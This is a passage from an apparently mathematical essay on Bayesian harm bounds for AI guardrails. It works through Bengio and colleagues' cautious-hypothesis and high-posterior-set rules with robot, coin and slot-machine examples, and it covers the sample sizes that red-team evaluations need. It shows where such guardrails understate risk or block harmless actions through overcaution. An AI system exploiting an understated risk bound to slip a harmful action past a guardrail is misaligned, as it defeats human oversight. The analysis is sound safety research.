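where $\rho_\tau$ is the affinity between $\tau$ and the truth. If all the affinities are below some number smaller than 1, and the square roots of the prior weights have a finite sum, the whole expression shrinks exponentially. Walker (2004), in *New approaches to Bayesian consistency*, introduced this condition on the square roots, in a version that also covers continuous classes. Weights proportional to $1/k^3$ or $2^{-k}$ satisfy it. Weights proportional to $1/k^2$ just miss, because their square roots are proportional to $1/k$, and the sum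 of $1/k$ is infinite.

The condition is partly an artefact of the proof, since some priors that fail it still concentrate exponentially. But a gap between the truth and its rivals isn't enough on its own to guarantee exponential concentration. Suppose each observation is an endless row of coin tosses, such as the binary digits of a random number between 0 and 1. Under the truth every toss is fair. Rival $k$ is identical except that toss $k$ is always heads. Every rival is very different from the truth, with an affinity of about 0.71. If the truth holds, each row has a one in two chance of refuting any given rival, so a rival lasts two rows on average.

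There are infinitely many rivals, however. After $t$ rows only about one in $2^t$ has survived, but each row doubled the survivors' odds, so a survivor's odds are now $2^t$ times what they were. Beyond roughly position $2^t$ in the list, where there are many survivors, these two effects cancel and the rivals as a group keep the prior weight they began with. If the prior weights are proportional to $1/(k\log^2 k)$, a very heavy tail, the weight beyond position $2^t$ falls only like $1/t$. Rivals that start with half the total weight will typically still have about 3% of the total after 20 rows and 0.7% after 100.

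With so many rivals, some will match the log by luck. Barron, Schervish and Wasserman give a continuous example of this, in which the prior gives too much weight to densities that jump up beside each data point and drop just afterwards, and the posterior fails to concentrate near the truth. By Proposition 3.1, the posterior must concentrate if the truth has positive prior weight, but it may do so slowly. Walker notes that the square roots of the prior weights in their example have an infinite sum.

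The more familiar requirement is that the prior put positive weight near the truth. *Criteria for posterior consistency* (2013) contrasts this with Walker's condition, which also limits how much weight the prior may put far from the truth. So in a prior over a long list of explanations, the weights should drop off quickly enough that the explanations far down the list have too little combined weight to compete.

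Without a gap, the posterior can still concentrate near the truth. Closeness is usually measured by the Hellinger distance, $\sqrt{2 - 2\rho}$, which is zero for identical distributions. Walker, Lijoi and Prünster (2007), in *On rates of convergence for posterior distributions in infinite-dimensional models*, consider a countable list of densities and assume that the square roots of their prior weights have a finite sum. If the prior also puts enough weight near the truth, as it does when the true hypothesis has positive weight, almost all the posterior weight ends up within a distance of the truth that shrinks nearly as fast as $1/\sqrt{t}$. The nearby coins from the earlier example would all be within this distance. Such rates are natural for continuous classes.

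Barron and Cover (1991), in *Minimum complexity density estimation*, had already measured speed by closeness. Their estimator picks the hypothesis with the shortest total description of itself and the data. If the length of a hypothesis's description is the logarithm of one over its prior weight, this is simply the hypothesis with the most posterior weight. They bound its rate of convergence by an *index of resolvability*, the smallest value over all hypotheses $\tau$ of

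$$D(\tau^* \| \tau) + \frac{1}{t}\log\frac{1}{P(\tau)}.$$

This value balances a hypothesis's accuracy against its prior plausibility. For the robot, the false 1% rate has the smallest value up to run 16, and the true 5% rate does afterwards. With few data, a false hypothesis that the prior favours can be the best available description, even if the data will eventually single out the true one.

### The price of rare harm

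Everything so far has involved events that happen often enough to count. Suppose instead that a machine causes harm on one run in a million, and the only rival hypothesis puts the rate at one in ten million, with equal prior weight. The relative entropy is

$$10^{-6}\log 10 - (10^{-6} - 10^{-7}) \approx 1.40 \times 10^{-6}$$

per run, to a very good approximation. The average log odds reach 100 to 1 after $4.605/(1.40 \times 10^{-6})$ runs, or about 3.3 million. If the lower rate is the true one, it takes about 6.9 million.

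Each run without harm shifts the odds by less than a millionth, so most of the evidence for the higher rate comes from harmful runs, each of which multiplies the odds by ten. On average, 3.3 million runs include about 3.3 harmful ones, which means people have to let the harm happen several times to learn the rate this way.

When two rates are small and in a fixed ratio, their relative entropy is proportional to the rates, so the number of runs needed scales as one over the rate. The same scaling limits the testing of AI models. In a red-team evaluation, testers try to provoke a model into harmful output. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares a harm rate of $p$ with a rate of $p/2$ and calculates how many prompts a test needs for a result with no harmful output to shift the odds by a given factor towards the lower rate. The prompts must be approximately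 independent.

| Higher of the two harm rates | Prompts for a clean result to shift the odds 10-fold | Prompts for a 100-fold shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. That is plenty for a rate of one in a hundred but far too few for the rarest harms, which tend to worry people most. At a rate of one in a million, the same formula gives over 9 million prompts for the 100-fold shift. My machine's two hypotheses would be somewhat easier to tell apart because their rates differ by a factor of ten, but that shift would still take about 5.1 million clean runs.

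### Evidence from ordinary observations

These sample sizes assume that the log records only harm, but other data can also separate the hypotheses. Suppose the log also records near misses, which occur on one run in a hundred under the hypothesis with harm on one run in a million, and on one run in a thousand under its rival. From near misses alone, the relative entropy is about 0.014 per run, and the average log odds reach 100 to 1 after about 330 runs instead of 3.3 million. The average count over those runs is again about 3.3, but of near misses instead of harms.

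Adding to the log never weakens the average evidence, because the relative entropy of the full record is that of the harm record plus the average relative entropy of everything else, given the harm record. The second term can't be negative, and it is zero only if the two hypotheses assign the same conditional distribution to the rest of the log.

In the experiment by Bengio and colleagues, nearly all the evidence is of this kind. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten slot-machine arms, and the machine explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold. The average reward of each arm depends on a hidden vector of ten zeros and ones that the agent must infer, so each reward is also evidence about the other arms, including those the agent has never pulled. Rewards have variance 1, so if two candidate vectors imply average rewards one unit apart for some arm, each pull of that arm has a relative entropy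 of 1/2. On average, about nine pulls would move the odds from even to 100 to 1 in favor of the true vector.

Kaur makes a similar point about testers who search actively for failures. Suppose a campaign provokes harmful output from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time. One failed campaign then multiplies the odds in favour of the acceptable model by nine, and three independent failed campaigns multiply them by more than 700. A fixed list of prompts would need roughly 4,400 clean answers to shift the odds as much as one failed campaign, if the harm rates under the two hypotheses were one in 1,000 and one in 2,000. But a high success rate is useful only if it differs between the hypotheses. If the campaign also succeeded 85% of the time against acceptable models, five failed campaigns together would shift the odds less than one does in the first case.

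The shortcut depends on how the hypotheses relate ordinary observations to harm. Suppose the class also contains a hypothesis under which near misses occur on one run in a hundred, as they do under the true hypothesis, but harm occurs on only one in ten million. Near misses can't distinguish this hypothesis from the true one, however many the log contains. Only the harm record can, and that takes 3.3 million runs.

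## From concentration to a bound on harm

Once the true hypothesis has more posterior weight than any other, proving the harm bound takes only two more inequalities. Bengio and colleagues first prove a bound for a general quantity (Lemma 3.2), then apply it to harm.

Suppose that each hypothesis $\tau$ gives a number $f(\tau, Z_{1:t})$ after $t$ observations. The number must never be negative and must never exceed some fixed ceiling $B$. Lemma 3.2 assumes the four conditions of Proposition 3.1. With probability 1, there is then an $N$ such that, for every $t \geq N$ and every hypothesis $\tilde\tau$ that maximises $P(\tau \mid Z_{1:t})\, f(\tau, Z_{1:t})$,

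$$f(\tau^*, Z_{1:t}) \leq f(\tilde\tau, Z_{1:t}).$$

Proposition 3.3, the harm bound, is the case in which $f$ is the harm probability in a context $x$. The maximiser $\tilde\tau$ is then the cautious hypothesis, and

$$P(H = 1 \mid x, \tau^*, Z_{1:t}) \leq P(H = 1 \mid x, \tilde\tau, Z_{1:t}).$$

### The proof

Write $w(\tau)$ for the posterior weight of $\tau$ at time $t$ and $f(\tau)$ for its number. By statement (b) of Proposition 3.1, there is an $N$ from which the true hypothesis outweighs every other. Take any $t \geq N$ and any maximiser $\tilde\tau$. Then

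$$w(\tau^*)\, f(\tilde\tau) \;\geq\; w(\tilde\tau)\, f(\tilde\tau) \;\geq\; w(\tau^*)\, f(\tau^*).$$

The first inequality holds because the truth has at least as much weight as $\tilde\tau$ and $f(\tilde\tau)$ is not negative. The second holds because $\tilde\tau$ has the largest product. Dividing by $w(\tau^*) > 0$ gives $f(\tilde\tau) \geq f(\tau^*)$. So a hypothesis with less weight than the truth can match the truth's product only if its harm probability is at least as high.

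The proof assumes that a maximiser exists, which is true because $f$ is bounded and the weights sum to 1. Bengio and colleagues mention only that $f$ and the weights are bounded, which isn't quite enough, because the infinite list 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, ... is bounded but has no largest member. If some hypothesis has a positive product $m$, any hypothesis with weight below $m/B$ has a product below $m$ and can't be the maximiser. Because the weights sum to 1, at most $B/m$ hypotheses have a weight of $m/B$ or more, and a finite list always has a largest member. If every product is zero, every hypothesis is a maximiser, but then $f(\tau^*)$ is also zero and the inequality is trivial.

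Without the ceiling, there might be no cautious hypothesis. For example, if the weights were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the expected damage under the corresponding hypotheses were 3, 9, 27 and so on, the products would grow forever and no hypothesis would have the largest one.

$f$ can be any quantity we can calculate from the hypotheses, as long as it doesn't exceed the ceiling, such as the expected repair bill up to some maximum or the probability that the robot's battery fails. If $f$ is the probability that no harm occurs, the lemma gives a lower bound on the true probability of harm. From the same $N$ on, the hypothesis that maximises weight times $f$ has a harm probability no higher than the true one.

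The choice of $N$ depends only on the posterior weights, not on $f$, so the same $N$ works for every context and every action, including actions nobody had thought of when the data came in. This is stronger than a separate guarantee for each context, because those guarantees could have different values of $N$ with no largest one. After $N$, the rule does not understate the risk of any action, which a guardrail needs because the system proposing the actions may have seen all the data and may be searching for an action whose risk is understated.

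The search for the cautious hypothesis does not have to find the one with the largest product either. The second inequality requires only that the product of the hypothesis we find is at least as large as the truth's.

### Three numbers from the same weights

The bound is the harm probability of the cautious hypothesis. It is easy to confuse with the maximised product, which multiplies that probability by the hypothesis's weight, and with the posterior average, which sums these products over all hypotheses. For the robot, whose true collision rate is 5%, the three numbers are as follows.

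| Data so far | Harm probability of the cautious hypothesis (the bound) | Maximised product | Posterior average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| 22 runs, no collisions | 5% | 0.84% | 1.70% |
| 23 runs, no collisions | 1% | 0.84% | 1.67% |
| 400 runs, 20 collisions | 5% | just under 5% | just under 5% |

The maximised product can't exceed the bound or the average, because it is a fraction of the bound and one term of the average. Either the bound or the average can be larger. After 23 clean runs, for example, the "cautious" hypothesis gives a lower probability of harm than the average does.

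Bengio's original sketch compared the product with a threshold. This is a reasonable way to look for dangerous possibilities, but the product is a poor guide to the size of the true risk because it shrinks when the weight is spread over many hypotheses. Suppose a thousand hypotheses have equal weight and each gives a 90% probability of harm. Each product is then 0.09%, so a 1% threshold would allow the action even though harm is very likely under every hypothesis.

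The maximised product is at least the true harm probability times $w(\tau^*)$, the weight of the true hypothesis. The true harm probability is therefore at most the maximised product divided by $w(\tau^*)$. We don't know $w(\tau^*)$, but with probability at least $1 - \delta$ it never falls below $\delta P(\tau^*)$, where $P(\tau^*)$ is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues therefore divide the maximised product by $\delta P(\tau^*)$ in Proposition 4.3.

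For the robot, with $\delta = 0.1$ and a prior weight of 0.3 on the truth, the divisor is 0.03. The bound is 67% before the first run and 28% after 23 clean ones, so it holds in both cases, unlike the cautious hypothesis's 1%. But after 400 runs and 20 collisions the bound is 167%, which is uninformative, even though the posterior has by then nearly settled which hypothesis is true. Bengio and colleagues warn that the division can push the bound far above 1. The engineers would also have to divide by less than 0.03, because they don't know that the truth isn't the hypothesis with a prior weight of only 0.1.

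If every rival hypothesis understates the harm, the posterior average does too after any finite number of runs. Bengio and colleagues tried both rules as guardrails on their exploding slot machine, in 10,000 episodes of at most 25 pulls. The guardrail based on the average allowed no explosions when the rejection threshold was strict, but frequent explosions when it was loose. The guardrail based on the cautious hypothesis was about as conservative as the strictest alternative they tried, which rejected almost every action, so it kept explosions low but earned little reward. The experiment doesn't test the proposition, because the agent's choices depended on earlier rewards and the data were therefore not i.i.d.

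The 2026 paper *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* returns to the posterior average. Its guardrail uses a neural network trained to approximate the posterior probability of harm, and Bengio and colleagues also use that probability to define which predictors count as dangerous. By that standard, the correct probability of harm for the robot after 23 clean runs would be 1.67%.

### Twenty-three clean runs

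Up to a common factor, the products of the three hypotheses after $t$ runs without a collision are

$$0.006 \times 0.99^t, \qquad 0.015 \times 0.95^t, \qquad 0.020 \times 0.80^t$$

for the rates of 1%, 5% and 20%. The 20% rate has the largest product at first, but the 5% rate overtakes it at the second clean run. The 1% rate then catches up slowly, because each clean run raises its product relative to the true one by a factor of $0.99/0.95 \approx 1.042$. It starts 2.5 times behind, and $\log 2.5 / \log 1.042$ is about 22.2, so 22 clean runs leave it barely short and 23 put it ahead. After 22 runs the products are 0.00481 for the 1% rate and 0.00485 for the true one. After 23 they are 0.00476 and 0.00461.

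The cautious hypothesis is now the 1% rate, and the bound is five times too low. If the engineers allow the fast route whenever the bound is below 2%, they will first allow it after 23 clean runs, although the robot still collides on one run in twenty. The probability of 23 clean runs in a row is $0.95^{23} \approx 0.31$, so this would not be unusual.

The rule does better than the posterior in one respect. The 1% rate has had more weight than the true rate from the beginning, but the bound held for the first 22 runs. The bound fails only when the 1% rate has at least five times the true rate's weight, because its harm probability is five times lower. It has 4.96 times the weight after 22 clean runs and 5.16 times after 23. A collision on the next run would cut this ratio to about 1.03 and bring the bound back to 5%, and the bound would fail again after another 39 clean runs.

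How easily the bound fails depends on the action as well as the data. Suppose the engineers want to approve a shift of 100 runs and count any collision during the shift as harm. The harm probability is then about 63% at the 1% rate, 99.4% at the 5% rate and almost 100% at the 20% rate. Before the robot has moved, the products of weight and harm probability are 0.380, 0.298 and 0.100. The cautious hypothesis is therefore the 1% rate, which gives a bound of 63% for the shift when the true figure is 99.4%. For a single run, also before any data, the bound is 20%, safely above the true 5%. The harm probabilities at the 1% and 5% rates differ fivefold for one run but less than twofold for the shift, so a much smaller lead in weight is enough to make the rule choose the 1% rate and give a bound that is too low.

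Approving the runs one at a time doesn't avoid the issue. In the slot-machine experiment, even a guardrail with access to the true harm probabilities allowed many explosions when it accepted risks of up to 10% per pull. Bengio and colleagues point out that 25 pulls, each with a 10% risk, cause at least one explosion about 93% of the time.

The clean log is also relevant when a computer can only estimate the weights. Bengio sorted the possible errors into missing hypotheses, spurious ones and slightly inaccurate probabilities. He considered missing hypotheses the serious danger and worried less about spurious ones, which would make the system reject safe actions. That ranking is right for a system that refuses an action whenever any plausible hypothesis predicts major harm. But under the rule that picks a single maximiser, a spurious hypothesis with a low harm probability and too much weight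 can be chosen over the true one, as the 1% rate is here.

### How likely the bound is to fail

Proposition 3.3 guarantees that $N$ exists, but Bengio and colleagues don't estimate how likely the bound is to fail at a given time. The following derivation, which is not in their paper, combines their proof with the square-root bound on a rival's odds.

Write $h^*$ for the true harm probability in some context and $h_\tau$ for the one under $\tau$, and assume that neither depends on past observations. Suppose the bound fails at time $t$, so that $h_{\tilde\tau} < h^*$. The cautious hypothesis has the largest product, so $w(\tilde\tau)\, h_{\tilde\tau} \geq w(\tau^*)\, h^*$, and its posterior odds against the truth are

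$$O_t(\tilde\tau) = \frac{w(\tilde\tau)}{w(\tau^*)} \geq \frac{h^*}{h_{\tilde\tau}} > 1.$$

(If $h_{\tilde\tau}$ were zero, all the products would be zero, including the truth's, and $h^*$ could not be larger.) So the bound can fail only if some hypothesis that understates the harm has odds at least as large as the factor by which it understates it. We apply the square-root bound to each such hypothesis, with $c = h^*/h_\tau$, and add up the results:

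$$P(\text{the bound fails at time } t) \;\leq \sum_{\tau:\; 0 < h_\tau < h^*} \sqrt{\frac{P(\tau)\, h_\tau}{P(\tau^*)\, h^*}}\;\, \rho_\tau^{\,t}.$$

The expression under the root is the ratio of two products, each a prior weight times a harm probability. For a single run of the robot, only the 1% rate understates the harm, and the ratio is $0.006/0.015 = 0.4$. With $\rho \approx 0.99215$, the probability of failure is at most $0.632 \times 0.99215^t$, which drops below 1% at run 527. The same bound covers a failure at any later run.

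This example is small enough that we can also calculate the exact probability that the bound fails. It fails after $k$ collisions in $t$ runs if $t$ is at least about $22.2 + 40.0k$, so we need the probability that the robot has had so few collisions.

| Runs | Exact probability that the bound fails | Upper estimate from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 31% | 53% |
| 63 | 17% | 39% |
| 200 | 2.6% | 13% |
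| 400 | 0.42% | 2.7% |
| 527 | 0.12% | just under 1% |

The exact probability falls overall but sometimes jumps up. Just before run 63 it is about 4%, because only a log with no collisions would break the bound. At run 63 it jumps to 17%, because a log with one collision now breaks it too. It stays below 1% from run 344 on, so the formula requires about one and a half times as many runs as necessary.

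We can also bound the probability that the bound *ever* fails for a single run. The odds of the 1% rate against the true rate start at 2 to 1 and must reach 5 to 1 for the bound to fail. The mean of these odds never rises, so by Ville's inequality they ever reach 5 to 1 with probability at most 2/5. The chance that the robot's engineers see the bound fail at least once is between 31% and 40%, and almost all of that risk lies in the first few hundred runs.

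If the true rate is 1%, no hypothesis understates it and the bound never fails. If it is 20%, both lower rates understate it, and the formula's value drops below 1% at run 156. Whichever of the three rates is true, 527 runs are enough for decisions about single runs. For the shift of 100 runs, the same formula gives 601. To cover all possible actions at once, the engineers can wait until run 629, from which point the correct hypothesis always has the highest posterior probability, with probability at least 99%.

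The formula treats every shortfall alike, whatever its size. If the class contains all fractions as collision rates and the true rate is 5%, a bound of 4.99% counts as a failure. Such failures can remain likely for a very long time because rates this close are hard to tell apart, but they matter little. Anyone who cares only about errors of a factor of two or more can restrict the sum to hypotheses with $h_\tau \leq h^*/2$, which removes the rates close to the true one.

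Large errors last longer when harm is rare. Suppose the machine causes harm on one run in a million, the only rival hypothesis puts the rate at one in ten million, and the two have equal prior weights. At first the true hypothesis has the larger product of posterior weight and harm probability. After about 2.56 million runs without harm, the rival becomes the cautious hypothesis and the bound drops to a tenth of the true risk. The probability of seeing no harm for that long is about 8%. The formula puts the probability of failure below 1% only after about 14.8 million runs, by which time the machine will have caused harm about fifteen times on average.

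## When the bound comes down to the true harm probability

Proposition 3.3 guarantees only that the bound is eventually at least as high as the true harm probability. A bound that was always 100% would also satisfy the proposition's inequality, but a guardrail built on it would block every action. Whether the bound ever gets close to the true probability depends on whether the harm can happen at all.

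Let $\varepsilon$ be the combined posterior weight of all the false hypotheses, so that the true one has weight $1 - \varepsilon$, and let $h^*$ be the true harm probability of some action. No false hypothesis has a weight above $\varepsilon$ or a harm probability above 1, so its product of the two is at most $\varepsilon$. The product for the true hypothesis is $(1-\varepsilon)h^*$. The true hypothesis therefore has the largest product whenever

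$$h^* > \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon},$$

and then it is the cautious hypothesis and the bound equals $h^*$ exactly. For i.i.d. data $\varepsilon$ tends to 0 with probability 1, so the bound eventually becomes exact for any action with a fixed positive harm probability, even if the class is infinite.

After the robot's 400 runs and 20 collisions, $\varepsilon \approx 1.3 \times 10^{-7}$ if the true collision rate is 5%. The bound then equals the true harm probability for every action whose true harm probability is above roughly one in 7 million, including actions the robot has never tried.

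The condition is stricter than necessary because it allows for a single rival that holds all of $\varepsilon$ and predicts certain harm. Against a rival with harm probability $h_\tau$, the true theory has the larger product of posterior and harm probability once the rival's odds relative to it fall below $h^*/h_\tau$. This is why, for one run on the fast route, the 5% rate has a larger product than the 20% rate after only two clean runs.

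The bound comes down to the true harm probability in jumps, because it always equals the harm probability of one hypothesis and changes only when another hypothesis replaces that one.

### Harm that cannot happen

If $h^* = 0$, the condition can never hold, because the product for the true hypothesis is zero however much weight it has, and any surviving hypothesis that gives the harm a positive probability has a larger product.

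Consider a coin and two hypotheses with equal prior weight. The true hypothesis gives heads a probability of 50%, and the false one gives it 60%. For an action that nobody has tried, the true hypothesis gives a harm probability of 0 and the false one gives 1. Suppose 10,000 tosses produce 5,000 heads. Each pair of one head and one tail multiplies the odds of the false hypothesis by $(0.6 \times 0.4)/(0.5 \times 0.5) = 0.96$, so its weight falls to about $0.96^{5000} \approx 2 \times 10^{-89}$.

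The false hypothesis is still the cautious one, because $2 \times 10^{-89} \times 1$ is more than $1 \times 0$. The bound on harm is therefore still 100%, and further tosses will not change it. The false hypothesis's weight could fall to zero only after an observation to which it assigns probability zero, and it assigns positive probability to both heads and tails.

If the true hypothesis instead gives the action a harm probability of one in a million, the false hypothesis stops being the cautious one when its odds fall below one in a million. The log odds move by 0.0204 per toss on average and $\log 10^6 \approx 13.8$, so this takes about 680 tosses. The bound then drops from 100% to 0.0001% in a single toss. For a harm probability of one in a billion, it would take about 1,015 tosses. The number of tosses needed grows only with the logarithm of $1/h^*$, far more slowly than if people had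 to learn the rate by watching the harm occur. If $h^*$ is zero, the bound never drops.

The exception can make a guardrail allow the more dangerous of two actions and block the safer one. Suppose the robot also has a slow route through an empty hall. Under the 1% and 5% hypotheses, it can't collide there. Under the 20% hypothesis, its brakes are faulty and it collides on 10% of slow runs. After 400 fast runs with 20 collisions, the 20% hypothesis has a weight of about $2 \times 10^{-17}$, but it is the only one with a positive product for the slow route. The bound is therefore 10% for the slow route, compared with 5% for the fast one. With a threshold of 7%, the guardrail would block the slow route, where the robot can't collide, and allow the fast route, where it collides on 5% of runs.

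Bengio and colleagues put overcaution first on their list of open problems. They worry that simple hypotheses might fit even a very large dataset and still wrongly predict harm, and they suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could help. In the coin example, though, the data refute the false hypothesis about as thoroughly as data can. The rule is overcautious there because it has no minimum weight below which it ignores a hypothesis.

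How much this matters depends on whether hypotheses assign probabilities of exactly zero. A hypothesis written as a program might do so if one of its rules makes an outcome impossible, but a neural network usually doesn't. Bengio and colleagues (2026) keep the trained predictor's outputs strictly between 0 and 1 so that training behaves well, although the exact posterior probabilities it approximates may be 0 or 1.

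One can also remove the zeros deliberately by replacing each harm probability $h_\tau$ with the larger of $h_\tau$ and a small floor $\eta$. Lemma 3.2 applies to any bounded quantity, so the resulting bound is still eventually high enough. It comes down to the larger of $h^*$ and $\eta$. In the coin example with a floor of one in a million, the bound again takes about 680 tosses to come down. Someone who would accept a risk of one in a thousand loses nothing by using this floor.

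A floor doesn't help with the opposite error, a bound that is too low because the data are misleadingly favorable. After 23 clean runs on the fast route, the engineers' bound would still be 1% instead of 5%. Dividing by $\delta P(\tau^*)$, as in Proposition 4.3, does protect against this error, and the resulting bound also tends to zero when harm is impossible. In the coin example with $\delta = 0.1$, it is about $5 \times 10^{-88}$ after the 10,000 tosses. But if harm is possible, the bound converges to $h^*/(\delta P(\tau^*))$, which for the coin is 20 times too high.

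### The high-posterior set

A better repair is to ignore hypotheses with too little weight and take the highest harm probability among the rest. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) introduced this way of selecting hypotheses for a program that learns to imitate a human demonstrator. The program keeps the leading hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Where the hypotheses disagree, these probabilities sum to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the program asks the demonstrator to choose. Bengio and colleagues select hypotheses about harm in the same way, but take the highest probability instead of the lowest.

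Rank the hypotheses by posterior weight, with ties in any order, and call the weights $w_1 \geq w_2 \geq w_3 \geq \dots$ For a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the *high-posterior set* contains the hypothesis in place $n$ if

$$w_n \geq \alpha\,(w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n).$$

A hypothesis's own weight counts towards the sum. The first hypothesis is always in the set. The weights fall and the sums rise further down the ranking, so once one hypothesis fails the test, all those below it fail too.

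In the robot example, suppose $\alpha$ is just under 0.005. Before the first run, the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their shares of the running sums are 1, 0.33 and 0.1. All three hypotheses are in the set, so the bound for a fast run is 20%. After 23 clean runs, the shares are 1 for the 1% rate, 0.16 for the 5% rate and 0.001 for the 20% rate. The 20% rate is no longer in the set, but the true rate of 5% still is, so the bound is 5%, compared with 1% from the cautious hypothesis. If every run is clean, the true rate leaves the set only after 112 runs, and the probability of 112 clean runs is about 0.3%.

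With $\alpha = 1$ the set contains only the most probable hypothesis. As $\alpha$ falls towards 0, more hypotheses qualify, but the set is always finite. Each new member makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the running sum, so it multiplies that sum by at least $1/(1-\alpha)$, and the sum can't exceed 1. If $\alpha = 0.05$ and the leading hypothesis has half the weight, the set has at most 14 members.

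For i.i.d. data, the set shrinks to the true hypothesis alone. Suppose the true hypothesis has weight $1-\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon < \alpha/(1+\alpha)$, or equivalently $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon) < \alpha$. Since $\alpha$ is at most 1, $\varepsilon$ is below one half, so the true hypothesis ranks first. Any false hypothesis has weight at most $\varepsilon$, and its running sum includes the true hypothesis's weight. Its share of that sum is therefore at most $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon) < \alpha$, so the set excludes it. The maximum over the set is then the true harm probability, whether that is 5%, one in a million or zero.

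Because a hypothesis's own weight counts towards the sum, the slightly weaker condition $\varepsilon < \alpha$ is also enough if $\alpha$ is at most one half. In the coin example with $\alpha$ just under 0.05, the false hypothesis drops out when its odds are worse than 1 to 19, and the bound on the harmless action then falls from 100% to 0. The average log odds reach that threshold after about 145 tosses. The log odds vary between sequences of tosses, however, and it takes about 800 tosses before the false hypothesis is out of the set with probability 99%.

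### A bound that is never too low and eventually exact

The set also provides a guarantee for small samples, which the cautious hypothesis lacks. If $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the true hypothesis is in the set after every number of observations (Proposition 4.4). This is because, with at least this probability, the true hypothesis's posterior weight never falls below $\delta P(\tau^*)$, so it stays above $\alpha$. Any hypothesis with a weight of at least $\alpha$ passes the test because the running sum can't exceed 1. While the true hypothesis is in the set, the maximum harm probability over the set is at least the true harm probability (Proposition 4.5).

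For the coin, $P(\tau^*) = 1/2$, so an $\alpha$ just under 0.05 corresponds to $\delta = 0.1$. For the robot, with a prior weight of 0.3 on the truth and $\alpha$ just under 0.005, the probability that the truth ever leaves the set is at most 1.7%. The probability that the cautious hypothesis gives too low a bound at some point is at least 31%.

Bengio and colleagues prove these two propositions without assuming that the data are i.i.d., and they don't discuss what happens to the set in the i.i.d. case. Combining their result with the shrinkage argument gives a theorem.

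Assume the four conditions of Proposition 3.1. Choose $\delta$ between 0 and 1 and a positive $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$. Let $B_t(x)$ be the highest harm probability that any hypothesis in the high-posterior set gives for context $x$ after $t$ observations, and let $h^*_t(x)$ be the true one. Then:

1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, $B_t(x) \geq h^*_t(x)$ for every $t$ and every $x$.
2. With probability 1, there is an $N$ such that $B_t(x) = h^*_t(x)$ for every $t \geq N$ and every $x$.

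The first part is Proposition 4.5. For the second part, $\varepsilon$ tends to 0 by Proposition 3.1, so it stays below $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ from some $N$ on, and the set then contains only $\tau^*$.

The second part holds for any fixed $\alpha$ above 0. A poor choice of $\alpha$ weakens early protection or delays the exact answer, but it doesn't change the limit.

The same $N$ works for all contexts, but this isn't true of exactness for the cautious hypothesis. If there are infinitely many actions with arbitrarily small harm probabilities, the cautious bound at any given time may still be far too high for some of them. It may also never become exact for an action whose harm probability depends on past observations and shrinks faster than $\varepsilon$ does. The set avoids both problems because how it shrinks doesn't depend on harm.

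The set contains only the truth once the total odds of the rivals are below $\alpha$, so we can estimate $N$ with the square-root bound on those odds. For the robot with $\alpha$ just under 0.005, with probability at least 99%, the harm bound equals the true harm probability for every action from about run 970 on, whichever of the three rates is true.

### The two bounds and the posterior average

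The table compares the two bounds with the posterior average, using an $\alpha$ just under 0.005 throughout. In both coin examples, exactly half the tosses are heads, and harm is certain under the false hypothesis.

| Data so far | True harm probability | Cautious hypothesis | Maximum over the set | Posterior average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, no runs | 5% | 20% | 20% | 4.1% |
| Robot, 23 clean runs | 5% | 1% | 5% | 1.67% |
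| Robot, 400 runs, 20 collisions | 5% | 5% | 5% | just under 5% |
| Coin, 400 tosses | 0.0001% | 100% | 0.0001% | 0.029% |
| Coin, 10,000 tosses | 0 | 100% | 0 | about $2 \times 10^{-89}$ |

The cautious hypothesis gives the exact value once $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ is below $h^*$, and the set does once the same ratio is below $\alpha$. The cautious hypothesis therefore meets its condition first if the harm is more probable than $\alpha$, and the set does if the harm is rarer. In applications where the harm is grave, its true probability is probably below $\alpha$.

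The posterior average lies between $(1-\varepsilon)h^*$ and $(1-\varepsilon)h^* + \varepsilon$, so it is always within $\varepsilon$ of $h^*$, even when harm is impossible. It is hard to improve on as an estimate, but it isn't an upper bound, and it can be far too low when $\varepsilon$ is large, as it is after 23 clean runs.

Bengio and colleagues expect the set to be much harder to approximate than the posterior alone. It also takes more computation than the cautious hypothesis, which a program can find by searching for one large product. To find the set, the program has to rank the hypotheses and compute their combined weight. If the program misses a member with a high harm probability, the bound may be too low.

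### Choosing α

The first part of the theorem requires $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, where $P(\tau^*)$ is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. The user doesn't know which hypothesis is true, but in a finite class they can use the smallest prior weight instead. The robot's engineers give their least favoured hypothesis a weight of 0.1 and accept a failure probability of 5%, so their limit is 0.005. With equal weights on $K$ hypotheses, the requirement is $\alpha < \delta/K$. The exploding slot machine has 1,024 possible hidden vectors, so for $\delta = 0.05$ the limit would be about 0.00005.

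An infinite class has no smallest weight, so no single $\alpha$ works for every hypothesis that might be true. The user has to decide how small a prior weight the true hypothesis might have. Bengio suggested a prior that gives a hypothesis with a description of $L$ bits a weight proportional to $2^{-L}$, and argued that the correct hypothesis should have a description of reasonable length. With this prior, choosing $\alpha$ amounts to guessing the longest description the true hypothesis could need.

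In the coin example, a generous guess delays the exact answer only a little, because halving $\alpha$ allows for one more bit and adds only 34 tosses. Allowing for 100 bits with $\delta = 0.01$ would mean an $\alpha$ of about $8 \times 10^{-33}$ and a wait of about 3,600 tosses, which is tolerable. If the evidence arrives slowly, however, the same reduction in $\alpha$ can make the wait very long. Until the wait ends, the set may contain many hypotheses, any one of which can block an action. The strictest guardrail in the slot-machine experiment had an $\alpha$ close to 0 and rejected almost every action.

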